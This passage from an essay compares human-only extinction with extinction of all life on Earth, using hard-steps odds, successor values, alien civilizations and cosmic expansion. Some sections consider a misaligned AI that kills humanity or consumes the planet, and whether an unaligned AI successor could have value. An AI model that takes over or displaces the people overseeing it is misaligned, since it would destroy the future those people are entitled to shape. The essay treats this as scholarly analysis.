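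The disagreement is about how long such a change would typically take, starting from animals much like today's. If the typical wait is *W* and the time left is *R*, the chance that the change happens in time is 1 − e^(−*R*/*W*). The table uses a billion years for *R*.

| Typical wait | Chance of a second civilization in a billion years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 billion years | 63 percent |
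| 10 billion years | 10 percent |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1 percent |

Shulman's optimism fits the first row. Greaves and MacAskill's view that humanity has only a minuscule chance of re-evolving fits the last row, if that view also applies to other intelligent species.

If the last step was hard in Carter's sense, it typically takes longer than Earth's whole habitable period, which is 5.4 billion years if one billion years remain. The chance of repeating the step in that remaining time is then at most about 17 percent. With 1.86 billion years left, the limit rises to about 26 percent.

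However, nobody has shown that the last step, the origin of humans, was hard. Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes it, but Carter, like Lingam and Loeb, simply assumes that it belongs there. The even spacing of the steps somewhat supports this assumption. But we would also expect to look back on a long history of improbable events if the earlier steps were hard and the last one was easy.

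One civilization has arisen in the roughly 400 million years since oxygen reached modern levels. If that were the typical wait, the chance of another in the next billion years would be 92 percent, as a rough estimate. This figure is too optimistic, because anyone who makes the calculation must live on a planet where civilization has arisen at least once, however rare that is. On the other hand, animals with complex behavior are more varied now than they were 400 million years ago, so evolution would have a better starting point. We don't know enough to justify an estimate close to 0 or 100 percent.

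### Intelligence in other animals

Abilities that evolve repeatedly in separate groups are probably not very hard to evolve. Image-forming eyes, for instance, have evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues collect similar evidence for parts of intelligence. Crows use tools, and several species besides primates can solve puzzle boxes. Wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses use tools too, although the last ancestor they shared with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm with very little intelligence.

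Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans in a strict sense." Humans seem to differ from other animals mainly in how far they have developed their cognitive abilities and how they combine them.

This evidence makes it more likely that some species would again become good at solving problems. It is less useful for predicting whether a civilization would arise, because that also requires knowledge to build up over generations and a body that can make complicated things. Crows have no hands, and although octopuses have flexible arms, they usually live only a few years, mostly alone, and cannot light a fire underwater. Many separate lineages have evolved intelligence similar to a crow's, but as far as anyone knows only one has built cities.

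Humans may be part of the reason no other living species has human-like intelligence. Mills and colleagues suggest that such intelligence could have begun to evolve several times among our close relatives, and that our species then took over the niche and drove the others out. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates, though researchers still debate why they disappeared. If competition from humans holds other species back, human extinction would remove that obstacle. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they are weak evidence about whether crows or chimpanzees might evolve similar intelligence.

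Having several lineages from which intelligence could evolve again also makes the loss of any one less serious. Some crows and octopuses might well survive an asteroid that killed every chimpanzee.

### Fuel for a second industrial revolution

A new species might also become intelligent but fail to industrialize for lack of fuel. Coal powered the first industrial revolution, and humans have already mined much of the most accessible coal.

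If humans died out soon, however, most of the coal would still be in the ground. Known reserves exceed a trillion metric tons, over a century's supply at the present rate of mining, and much more lies in deposits that are not yet worth mining. Any intelligent descendants of chimpanzees would also appear millions of years from now. Erosion often removes tens of meters of rock in a million years, so by then it would have exposed some seams that are now deep underground and destroyed others.

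Over tens of millions of years, new coal would form. Much of the coal in Wyoming comes from swamps that grew about 60 million years ago, after the dinosaurs died out. A species that took 60 million years or more to evolve could use fuel that does not exist today. It could also smelt iron with charcoal, as people did for thousands of years, and get power from rivers and wind. A lack of fuel seems more likely to delay a second industrial civilization than to prevent it.

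Oxygen sets a firmer limit, because a fire in the open needs about 88 percent of today's oxygen level, according to Mills and colleagues. Ozaki and Reinhard's 1.08-billion-year figure is the time until oxygen falls below 1 percent of today's level, so open fires would stop burning sooner. An intelligent species that evolved late in the habitable period might never be able to smelt metal.

### If only microbes survive

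The outlook is much worse if the catastrophe kills all complex life. The table compares the billion years that probably remain with the time each stage took to lead to a civilization. The dates for the older stages are from Lingam and Loeb.

| Most advanced survivors | Time from that stage to civilization | Does it fit in a billion years? |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 6 to 7 million years | Yes |
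| Small mammals | 66 million years | Yes |
| The simplest animals | About 800 million years | Barely |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 billion years | No, and only just in the longest estimate |
| Photosynthetic bacteria | 2.7 billion years | No |
| Other microbes, such as those deep in the crust | At least 3.7 billion years | No |

Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention that some microbes might survive at the poles and at high altitudes for up to 2.8 billion years. Their survival would not give evolution more time to produce a civilization, because the planet would already be too hot for animals.

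Evolution might go faster a second time. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the original delay came from waiting for oxygen, which is already in the air. If photosynthetic bacteria survived, they could keep some of it there, and complex life might then return much faster than it first appeared. Surviving cells with a nucleus would be a further advantage, since complex multicellular life has evolved from such cells several times. But if only microbes in the crust survived, nothing would replace the oxygen. Rocks and volcanic gases would use it up within some millions of years, and complex life would have to wait for it to build up again.

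If the steps were hard, losing complex life would be almost as final for the long-run future as losing every cell. Suppose, for illustration, that each hard step typically takes 10 billion years and that a billion years remain. If apes survive, one step is left, and the chance of another civilization is about 10 percent. If only photosynthetic bacteria survive, evolution has to produce cells with a nucleus, complex multicellular life and intelligence, one after another, and the chance of completing all three in time is about 1 in 6,500. On a dead planet, life and photosynthesis would also have to begin again, and the chance falls to about 1 in 13 million.

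Nearly all of the 10 percent is lost by the time the last complex organism dies. Killing the bacteria too would remove only about 0.015 of a percentage point. If life starts as easily as Kipping's odds suggest, the bacteria matter even less, because new life could replace them fairly soon. The bacteria would matter much more if the later steps were also easy, since a planet that still had photosynthesis and oxygen might then produce animals again in time.

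## How good would a successor's future be?

A second civilization would make up for the loss of ours only if it did something worthwhile with the future. We can score that future on a scale where 1 is the value of the future humans would have made and 0 is the value of an empty universe. A score below 0 means the successor did more harm than good.

Harling suggested in the comments on his post that a successor's values were unlikely to differ predictably between catastrophes, so they shouldn't affect how risks compare. Michael Aird thought the assumption reasonable, but answered that the values still determine how much worse it is to kill everything than to kill only humans. Suppose Alice thinks a species that evolved after us would do things as valuable as humans would, while Bob thinks they would be 10 percent as valuable. If such a species were certain to evolve, human-only extinction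 would take away none of the long-run future's value in Alice's view and 90 percent of it in Bob's. Harling accepted that the successor's values matter in this way. Someone who values the successor's future at 0 sees no long-run difference between the two kinds of extinction, and someone who values it below 0 should consider sterilizing extinction the smaller loss.

Few people have tried to quantify how good a successor's future would be. The forum writer who sorted risks into human-bounded, Earth-bounded and unbounded scored another Earth species at 0.7 and aliens at 0.2, with little confidence in either figure. According to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, earlier work hardly compared space-faring civilizations with one another.

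Even the human future to which we would compare a successor's might not be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, modeled a civilization like today's spreading through space along with its animals. The total value was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight. They are more hopeful when they consider what future people would want, because people with very powerful tools might share our values or want things we are neutral about, but are unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad.

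### Another species from Earth

A successor descended from apes or other mammals would start with many of the traits humans started with. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many seem to pick up distress from one another, which psychologists call emotional contagion. To build a civilization, a species would also have to pass on knowledge and cooperate in large groups. Groups whose members cared about each other and about sharing fairly would probably do this better, so developing a civilization may favor traits we would want in a successor.

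But shared ancestry doesn't guarantee kindness. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close to us, yet chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbors, while bonobos are much more tolerant of strangers. Animals can also be kind within a group and cruel outside it, as humans are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. People built those farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer. A successor might similarly mistreat animals it took to other planets, or digital minds it created as workers. These could greatly outnumber the successor species, and their treatment would then matter more than how its members treated each other.

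We can assume less about a successor the more distantly it is related to us. Hens respond to distress in their chicks, but this may not extend to other chickens. Octopuses don't raise their young at all. A species might also learn to cooperate purely by calculation. It would then keep its bargains with anyone strong enough to enforce them and ignore everyone else.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano is fairly relaxed about such differences. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he imagined a catastrophe that killed every animal larger than a lizard. He would prefer humans to settle space, but he would be "pretty happy" for the lizards' descendants to do it instead. He would even be inclined to let them take over rather than run a significant risk of extinction. He expected them to want very different things than we do. He said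 that one of the most important open questions in philosophy is which other values we should be happy to see replace our own.

His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wasn't sure that humans were better. He argued that our civilization is one draw from a pool of those that might have evolved, so it isn't obvious that one descended from lizards would turn out worse. This is a good argument if goodness has a standard independent of us, but if the standard is human values, humans have an obvious advantage.

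### Would different minds agree about what is good?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, much as there are infinitely many prime numbers whether or not anyone has proved it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths exist in this sense, humans and AI have a decent chance of ending up with the same values. The argument applies equally to apes and aliens, since any of them could discover the same truths.

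But this works only if the successor can find the truths and cares about them, and both are open to doubt. A species may thrive despite false moral beliefs, so it may not discover its moral errors the way it discovers errors in arithmetic, when its bridges fall down. And a paperclip maximiser could understand perfectly that killing is wrong and still kill, because its goal is to make paperclips. *Against Coercion* avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is a genuine moral agent, which is much of what is in dispute.

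Anti-realists think values come from the minds that hold them, so they have no reason to expect every mind to reach the same conclusions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that even human moral intuitions might depend on where reflection starts, in which case careful thinkers could end up disagreeing more. But anti-realists can still expect some agreement, because similar problems may produce similar values. For example, any social animal has to deal with cheats. *Against Coercion* calls this second route to agreement convergent evolution.

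An anti-realist should therefore expect the most agreement with our close relatives, less with aliens, and perhaps very little with a machine that never had to live in a group. A realist who thinks that intelligent beings tend to find and follow moral truths should score all three about the same. They should also allow that humans may be wrong, so a successor could score above 1.

AI systems provide a little evidence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites studies suggesting that language models' moral reasoning improves as their general reasoning does, though it adds that nothing guarantees they will choose well. Realists might take this as a sign of convergence, but the models were trained on human writing and people judge their answers by human standards, so the improvement may reflect our own morality rather than an independent discovery.

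### Aliens

If nothing on Earth ever built another civilization, aliens might eventually settle the part of space that humans would have reached. Their future might be good, because only some civilizations get that far. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a civilization able to avoid extinction and colonize space, which humans have not yet shown they can do, would probably be well coordinated, and that its own members would therefore tend to live well.

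Christiano adds a moral reason to think well of aliens. In a 2018 post on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, he wrote that the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri would make him uncomfortable for much the same reasons as one country harming another. On this view, a flourishing alien civilization is good for its members, and that good counts even if we would find their way of life baffling.

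Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless expect colonization by anyone else, including another Earth species, to be worse than colonization by humans or their descendants. They judge the future by our reflected preferences, meaning what we would want after learning far more and thinking for a very long time. These preferences probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, which aliens would not share. They say we can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate than humans.

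They use two imaginary people to show why this matters. Chris thinks a human future in space would be good. The possibility of aliens replacing us could make human extinction seem worse to him if he thinks their future would be bad, or less serious if he thinks it would just be less good than ours. Ana thinks a human future in space would be bad, but she may still have no reason to welcome extinction. If she scores our future at −10 and an alien one at −20, and thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens would replace us, then extinction also scores −10 on average.

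The conclusion for Ana depends on the aliens filling space with beings who suffer. If they wanted only things she was neutral about, and created few minds that could feel anything, she might prefer them to us. Aliens can differ from humans without being worse by everyone's standards. We might also meet machines that had replaced the aliens who built them, and the value of that future would depend on what kind of AI those machines were.

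### The AI that replaced us

In a 2018 post, Christiano gave two reasons why a future shaped by AI could be good: the AI might do what humans want, or its own flourishing might be worth something. He worked mainly on the first, but guessed that the second would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by building an unaligned AI, which is a score of roughly 0.25 on the scale used here. He said that more thought could lower the percentage to 0 or raise it above 90.

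Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 1, a good successor must score at least 0.9. To show that such an AI is possible, he imagines simulating Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, and letting its members take over the real world. They would be an unaligned AI, since nobody would have designed their values, but they would have evolved much as we did. If they are good successors, some other unaligned AIs probably are too.

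Christiano doesn't think this shows that the AIs companies build would be good successors. He thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo maximizing some equivalent of profit as to imagine AIs as humanity's children, making strange art among the stars, as some people do. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things, since it might be wrong to mistreat an AI that we should never put in charge.

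Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Losing the Future*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that a feature of human life will be common in the distant future only if something powerful wants it there. A superintelligence would probably not need awareness to get things done. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, felt no pleasure at winning, and a pleasure-and-pain system would not have made it play better. An AI that started out aware might remove its awareness if being aware served none of its goals. They fear a region of space ten thousand light-years in radius where machines collect the energy of every star "and nobody and nothing is happy about this."

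They call their view of consciousness a guess. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence cares about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences even lower. But they say it wouldn't be shocking if training an AI happened to produce such a preference.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that much of this pessimism comes from a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximiser, or an AI with random preferences, and conclude that its future would be worthless. A real AI could be more conscious than humans, or more concerned with the welfare of others. One commenter who gave several reasons to prefer human control conceded that none of them made a "clear and strong case" that an unaligned AI would be less morally valuable.

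The future could also be partly good and partly worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups may end up dividing its resources. If several AIs with different goals shared the galaxy, one that valued happy minds could use its part to create a great many of them.

Christiano's 25 percent figure covers unaligned AIs in general, including those that would leave people alive. The figure would probably be lower for an AI that had killed every human, and lower still for one that had also destroyed the rest of the biosphere, because each is more likely to be indifferent to conscious beings.

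An AI's indifference could also make the score negative, meaning the future would be worse than an empty one. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and an AI might give its worker machines something similar if that was the most efficient way to control them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect that a misaligned AI might create many digital minds as tools without caring how they felt.

### When is a planet of machines sterile?

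If machines covered the Earth and every cell had died, the planet would be biologically sterile even if the machines were conscious. Whether its future had any value would depend on whether any of them were.

If nothing in a successor's future were conscious, that future would be no better than a lifeless planet, however much activity it contained. Soares makes this point with a parable in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement. An AI fills galaxies with extremely complex puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures dance and talk without ever repeating a speech. Nobody is watching the shows, and the AI has never felt anything.

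If the machines were aware and lived well, the end of biological life would still be a catastrophe for everything that had died, but the long-run future would not be lost. If they were aware and suffered, the outcome would be worse than a sterile planet. A biologist might therefore place the same catastrophe on the lowest rungs of the ladder, while someone concerned with the long-run future might place it somewhere quite different. An outside observer might be unable to tell which of these outcomes had occurred, because machines without feelings could still talk about having them.

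Happiness alone would not settle how good a successor's future would be either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that fills the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at its maximum forever. They call this a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider it close to the best possible outcome. Ana, who expects a human future to contain more suffering than happiness, should prefer the puppet shows to a human future.

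### What no successor could replace

Several philosophers deny that one good future can make up for the loss of another, as the argument so far assumes. Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it produces. He points to our capacity for language and reason, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. On his view, we should respond to this kind of value by preserving what has it. This explains why extinction would be bad without counting people who will never exist. It also means that trillions of happy successors would not cancel the loss, just as a new masterpiece would not replace a Rembrandt destroyed in a fire.

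Samuel Scheffler reaches a similar conclusion from his view that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Human extinction would end our songs, friendships, family celebrations and jokes. A successor might have equivalents that are just as good, but people who love ours want ours to continue.

Jonathan Knutzen has developed the idea that extinction would leave important business unfinished. Others could finish some of it. An alien physicist could complete a theory of the universe, and people could leave records to help a later species on Earth. But only humans can make peace between human nations or put right the wrongs their own societies have done.

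An obvious objection is that all this favors our own kind. The *New York Times* reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over future digital life. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has said it is arrogant to think our form should be the one that lasts forever. This objection has some force against Frick, since nothing on his list has to be human. If apes' descendants wrote music and argued about justice, they would have the same kind of value as we do, and an impartial observer might see no reason to mourn us more than them.

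Frick's defenders can answer that a replacement with the same kind of value is still not the same thing, as with the Rembrandt. They can also point out that parents favor their own children without thinking they matter more than anyone else's. Such partiality may justify humans in caring especially about human survival, but it would equally justify the apes' descendants in caring especially about their own. It doesn't show that the universe would be worse with them in our place.

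Yudkowsky and Soares largely escape the charge because they would welcome strange minds with values unlike ours, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object that most possible minds would not be as welcoming. A superintelligence with no respect for other ways of life could fill its part of space with whatever it wanted and leave no room for anyone else.

Someone who accepts that humanity has some final value can still score a successor above 0. If a tenth of what we would lose is irreplaceable, Alice's successor, which does everything else as well as we would have, scores 0.9 instead of 1. Only someone who thinks all of it is irreplaceable should score every successor at 0.

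## How much worse is sterilizing extinction for the long-run future?

Comparing the two kinds of extinction requires three numbers. The first is *r*, the chance that a new species evolves on Earth, builds a civilization and survives its own dangers. The second is *d*, the share of the original opportunity that remains by then. The third is *q*, the score of the successor's future.

Suppose for now that nobody else would use the part of space that humans could have reached. If only humans die out, the long-run future is worth *r* × *q* × *d* on average. Measured against the human future's score of 1, the losses are:

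Human-only extinction: 1 − *rqd*

Sterilizing extinction: 1

Sterilizing extinction is 1/(1 − *rqd*) times as bad. The table works through three cases.

| Case | *r* | *q* | *d* | *rqd* | Loss if only humans die | How many times as bad sterilization is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 4.9 |

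The values of *r* and *q* are guesses. The pessimistic *r* combines a 10 percent chance that another civilization evolves with a 50 percent chance that it then survives. The 10 percent figure is about right if the last step typically takes 10 billion years. The optimistic *r* requires both that intelligence evolves easily and that civilizations rarely destroy themselves.

The ratio is large only when *rqd* is close to 1, which requires *r*, *q* and *d* all to be high. If each is 0.8, sterilizing extinction is only about twice as bad as human-only extinction. If each is 0.9, it is 3.7 times as bad. A high ratio means that human-only extinction is less bad than people thought, not that sterilizing extinction is worse, since the loss from sterilizing extinction is 1 in every row.

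Someone unsure which row is right should average the values of *rqd*, not the ratios. Weighting the pessimistic and optimistic cases equally gives an average *rqd* of 0.41, and so a ratio of 1.7. Averaging the two ratios would give 2.9, which overstates the difference because the ratio rises steeply at high values of *rqd*.

More than one intelligent species might evolve after us. Harling noted that a new intelligent species could die in the same kinds of catastrophe that threaten us. But if other life survived, a third species could evolve. Suppose that each attempt has a 60 percent chance of producing a civilization and that each civilization has a 50 percent chance of surviving. The first attempt then has a 30 percent chance of success, as in the middle case. If the odds stayed the same and there were no time limit, repeated attempts would raise *r* to 0.43 and the ratio from 1.25 to 1.4.

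### What a delay costs

Unlike *r* and *q*, *d* depends mostly on things astronomers can measure. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a civilization that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth today could reach places now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The region's radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies.

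| Delay | Galaxies lost | *d* | A successor that might take this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 percent | 0.9998 | Apes' descendants, if they were very quick |
| 10 million years | 0.2 percent | 0.998 | Apes' descendants, at roughly the speed of the human lineage |
| 100 million years | 2 percent | 0.98 | Descendants of small mammals |
| 1 billion years | 20 percent | 0.8 | A species that evolved just before Earth became uninhabitable |

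The losses are Ord's rounded figures. Calculated from the change in radius, the loss over a billion years is about 17 percent. Even if Earth stays habitable for 1.86 billion years, the longest estimate, the last possible species could reach about 70 percent of what humans can reach now.

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss from delay matters, not the absolute loss of three galaxies a year. If waiting a year made a civilization's future better by one part in 5 billion, the wait would be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a successor that arrived 100 million years after us would make up for the delay if its future were about 2 percent better than ours. Uncertainty about *q* is far larger than 2 percent, so the delay hardly affects the comparison.

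Stars would also burn fuel while nobody was using their light. Ord thinks this need not matter much, because stars give off less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass, so a civilization that could use this energy would lose little by arriving after some stars had gone out. In any case, new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years.

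The speed of travel makes little difference when we compare humans with any successor, because the same limit would apply to both. A civilization limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one that traveled at nearly the speed of light, but this reduction would be the same for humans and their successor. A civilization that couldn't exceed about 0.2 percent of the speed of light might never leave the Milky Way, in which case the expansion of space wouldn't reduce the amount of matter it could reach.

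Delay would matter more if the long-run future took place only on Earth. If the planet has a billion habitable years left, each 100 million years of delay uses up a tenth of them, about five times the loss in the table. A species that evolved after 900 million years would have a tenth of the time humans could have had.

These figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Measurements fit this assumption but do not rule out every alternative. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a late civilization could reach, and *d* would be close to 1. If dark energy instead grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A late civilization would then have less time before this happened.

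### If aliens would use the space

So far, the space that humans leave unused stays empty. Let *a* be the average value of what aliens would do with it, on the same scale. It combines the chance that aliens would come, the share of the space they would take, and the score of their future. If they take the space only when no species from Earth does, the losses become:

Human-only extinction: 1 − *rqd* − (1 − *r*)*a*

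Sterilizing extinction that stays on Earth: 1 − *a*

A catastrophe that spreads through space: 1

A spreading catastrophe is worse because it also prevents what aliens would have done. Assuming that aliens are certain to take all the space, the next table sets *a* at 0.2, one forum writer's guess at the score for an alien future.

| Case | Loss if only humans die | Loss if all life on Earth dies | Loss if the catastrophe spreads |
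|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

In the pessimistic case, killing the rest of life on Earth adds almost nothing to the loss from human extinction. Whether the catastrophe spreads beyond Earth matters much more, because in this case aliens are a better hope for the long-run future than Earth's other species.

Sterilizing extinction is worse than human-only extinction only if *qd* is greater than *a*, meaning that another species from Earth would do more good with the space than aliens would. Someone who thinks every civilization would do equally well and aliens are sure to come soon should see little long-run difference between the two, and should attribute nearly all the loss to catastrophes that spread.

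*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) addresses how likely aliens are to come, starting from Carter's hard steps. If intelligence requires several of them, the chance that it has appeared on a planet rises steeply with time. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. Most civilizations should therefore appear far in the future, on planets much older than Earth is now, so humans seem to have arrived strangely early.

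Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that some civilizations are "grabby", meaning that they spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only when they meet one another. Once they fill the universe, no empty space is left for new civilizations to arise in, so a civilization that finds itself in empty space must have appeared early. Hanson and colleagues estimate how quickly grabby civilizations arise from the number of hard steps and the date of our own appearance. They infer that expansion is fast because we see no grabby civilizations. Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches in the sky, but the fastest would arrive soon after their light, so few observers would see them first.

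On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If humans died out, these civilizations would eventually take the space we would have settled. The chance that aliens come and the share they take would both be close to 1, so *a* would depend almost entirely on how good their future was.

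But the argument depends on hard steps, and Earth may have had only two or three, or none. Hanson and colleagues treat 3 to 12 as the plausible range for their measure of how steeply the chance rises with time, which is related to the number of hard steps on Earth but not the same. If there were few hard steps, and planets around the longest-lived stars cannot support advanced life, our arrival no longer looks so early, and the main reason for believing in grabby aliens disappears.

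The answer also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares two approaches. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, which makes it almost certain that the part of the future we could affect contains many grabby civilizations. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and it gives about an 85 percent chance that this part of the future contains no grabby civilizations. That chance falls below half for someone who is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

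If aliens would take all the available space whenever they exist, and their future scores 0.2, then *a* is about 0.2 on the first approach and 0.03 on the second. The difference comes from an unsolved problem in probability theory, so better telescopes might not resolve it soon.

Grabby neighbors would also increase the loss from delay. Suppose they are equally near in every direction and would meet our descendants in a billion years, with both sides expanding at the same speed. A species that set out 100 million years later would find them closer. Ignoring the expansion of space, the radius it could claim would shrink by 5 percent and the volume by 14 percent, compared with 2 percent in an empty universe. A delay of 500 million years would shrink the volume by 58 percent. The neighbors would take the galaxies that the late species missed, so not all of their value would be lost. With a delay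 of 100 million years, sterilizing extinction in the optimistic case would be 3.1 times as bad as human-only extinction, down from 4.3 times in the table above.

Catastrophes that spread would also have different limits. A misaligned AI expanding from Earth would be a grabby civilization, and it would presumably stop where it met others as powerful. It would take roughly the space humans would have taken, so the loss would be 1 minus the value of the AI's own future.

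Vacuum decay would spread through other civilizations' territory as well as ours. On Hanson and colleagues' figures, humans could expect to hold at most about 0.15 percent of the galaxies now within reach, and other civilizations would hold nearly all the rest. If a galaxy held by aliens were worth a fifth as much as one held by humans, destroying the alien galaxies would be a loss more than 100 times as large as losing the human future. Some of that value would have been realized before the decay arrived, but many stars would still have had trillions of years left to burn.

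### Humans might fail too

Humans could survive one catastrophe and die in the next, which is easy to forget when the human future is set at 1. Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, compares three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction for good, that new intelligent life would evolve if humans died out, and that the new species would then avoid its own extinction. Human extinction would improve the prospects of life from Earth only if the product of the second and third probabilities exceeded the first. Tonn thinks this is unlikely and concludes that life from Earth has its best chance with humans.

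The product of the last two probabilities is *r*, so if *h* is the chance that humans last, Tonn's condition is *r* > *h*, which is hard to meet. If a new species has a 50 percent chance of evolving, it would have to be more than twice as likely as humans to survive its own dangers. That is impossible if humans have a better than even chance of surviving theirs. Accounting for value and delay changes the condition to *rqd* > *h*, which is even harder to meet unless the successor's future would be better than ours.

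Tonn's comparison also leaves out what happens if humans survive now but fail later. If a later catastrophe killed only humans, their survival now would have delayed another species' chance somewhat but not removed it. But if humans eventually sterilized the planet, for example by building an AI that consumed it, no other species would have that chance. The condition *r* > *h* is therefore exact only if every human failure would also rule out a successor.

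Let *f* be the share of human failures that leave a successor its full chance. Ignoring differences in value and timing, humans are the better bet whenever:

*h* > *r*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *fr*)

If *r* is 0.3 and no human failure leaves other life a chance, humans need a better than 30 percent chance of lasting. If half of failures leave other life a chance, humans need only a better than roughly 18 percent chance. If all failures do, any chance above zero is enough. So the case for welcoming human extinction for the sake of other life depends on how likely humans are to destroy that life later.

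The chance that humans might fail later anyway also makes sterilizing extinction worse relative to human-only extinction, because human-only extinction then takes away less value. In the middle case, suppose that humans have an even chance of lasting, that any later failure would spare other life, and that the successor's prospects would stay at 0.2 however late humans failed. Human survival now would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Human-only extinction now would reduce this to 0.2, a loss of 0.4, while sterilizing extinction would lose all 0.6. Sterilizing extinction would therefore be 1.5 times as bad as human-only extinction, compared with 1.25 times if humans were sure to last.

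### The published examples, recomputed

In his comparison of the pathogen and the asteroid, Harling supposed that the pathogen had a 1 percent chance of striking in the next century and the asteroid a 0.01 percent chance. Counting only human deaths, the pathogen is 100 times as important. He then guessed that intelligent life would fail to return 70 percent of the time after the pathogen and 95 percent of the time after the asteroid:

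Pathogen: 1 percent × 0.70 = 0.7 percent

Asteroid: 0.01 percent × 0.95 = 0.0095 percent

With the corrected figure, the pathogen is about 74 times as important as the asteroid. Harling's post originally gave the asteroid's figure as 0.095 percent, which made the ratio only about 7. A reader spotted the misplaced decimal point, which had made the survival of other species look far more important than Harling's guesses implied.

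Harling was also unsure how to include his guess that intelligence would take 1 million years to return after the pathogen but 100 million after the asteroid. We can include it using Ord's figures, and the ratio moves only from 73.7 to 73.6. The successor's values affect the ratio more. If its future scored 0.7 instead of the 1 that Harling assumed, the pathogen would be about 82 times as important as the asteroid. The two risks would be equal if *rqd* after the pathogen were about 0.99 and the asteroid's other numbers were unchanged.

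The forum writer who scored an alien future at 0.2 multiplied value per year by the number of years a civilization could use the universe. If humans survive, they get 100 billion years at a value of 1 per year, for a total of 100. Another Earth species would take half a billion years to evolve and score 0.7 per year, for a total of about 70. Aliens would take 50 billion years to appear and score 0.2 per year, for a total of 10. The writer puts the loss at 30 if only humans die, 95 if all life on Earth dies and 100 if the catastrophe spreads beyond Earth. But the second loss should be 90 (100 minus 10), which makes the ratio 30:90:100.

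The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that the wider catastrophes are roughly three times as bad. The unstated assumption that *r* is 1 matters much more. If a new species takes half a billion years to evolve on average, and the chance of its evolving stays constant, there is a 14 percent chance that none evolves in the billion years available. Sterilizing extinction is then 2.3 times as bad as human-only extinction, rather than 3 times. If half of the species that did evolve then destroyed themselves, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

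Every input to that calculation is a guess, and the writer calls the figures of 50 billion and 100 billion years wild guesses. The model also leaves out the fact that the reachable universe is shrinking. A civilization that set out 50 billion years from now could reach less than a thousandth of the volume that a civilization setting out today could, so it would take a great many late alien civilizations to replace us.

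A commenter on Harling's post started instead from Ord's estimate of roughly a 16 percent chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The commenter assumed that a species as advanced as ours would evolve about every 500 million years, and that most of the future's value lies more than 0.8 to 1.2 billion years away. Allowing for successors reduced that estimate to between 9.8 and 12 percent.

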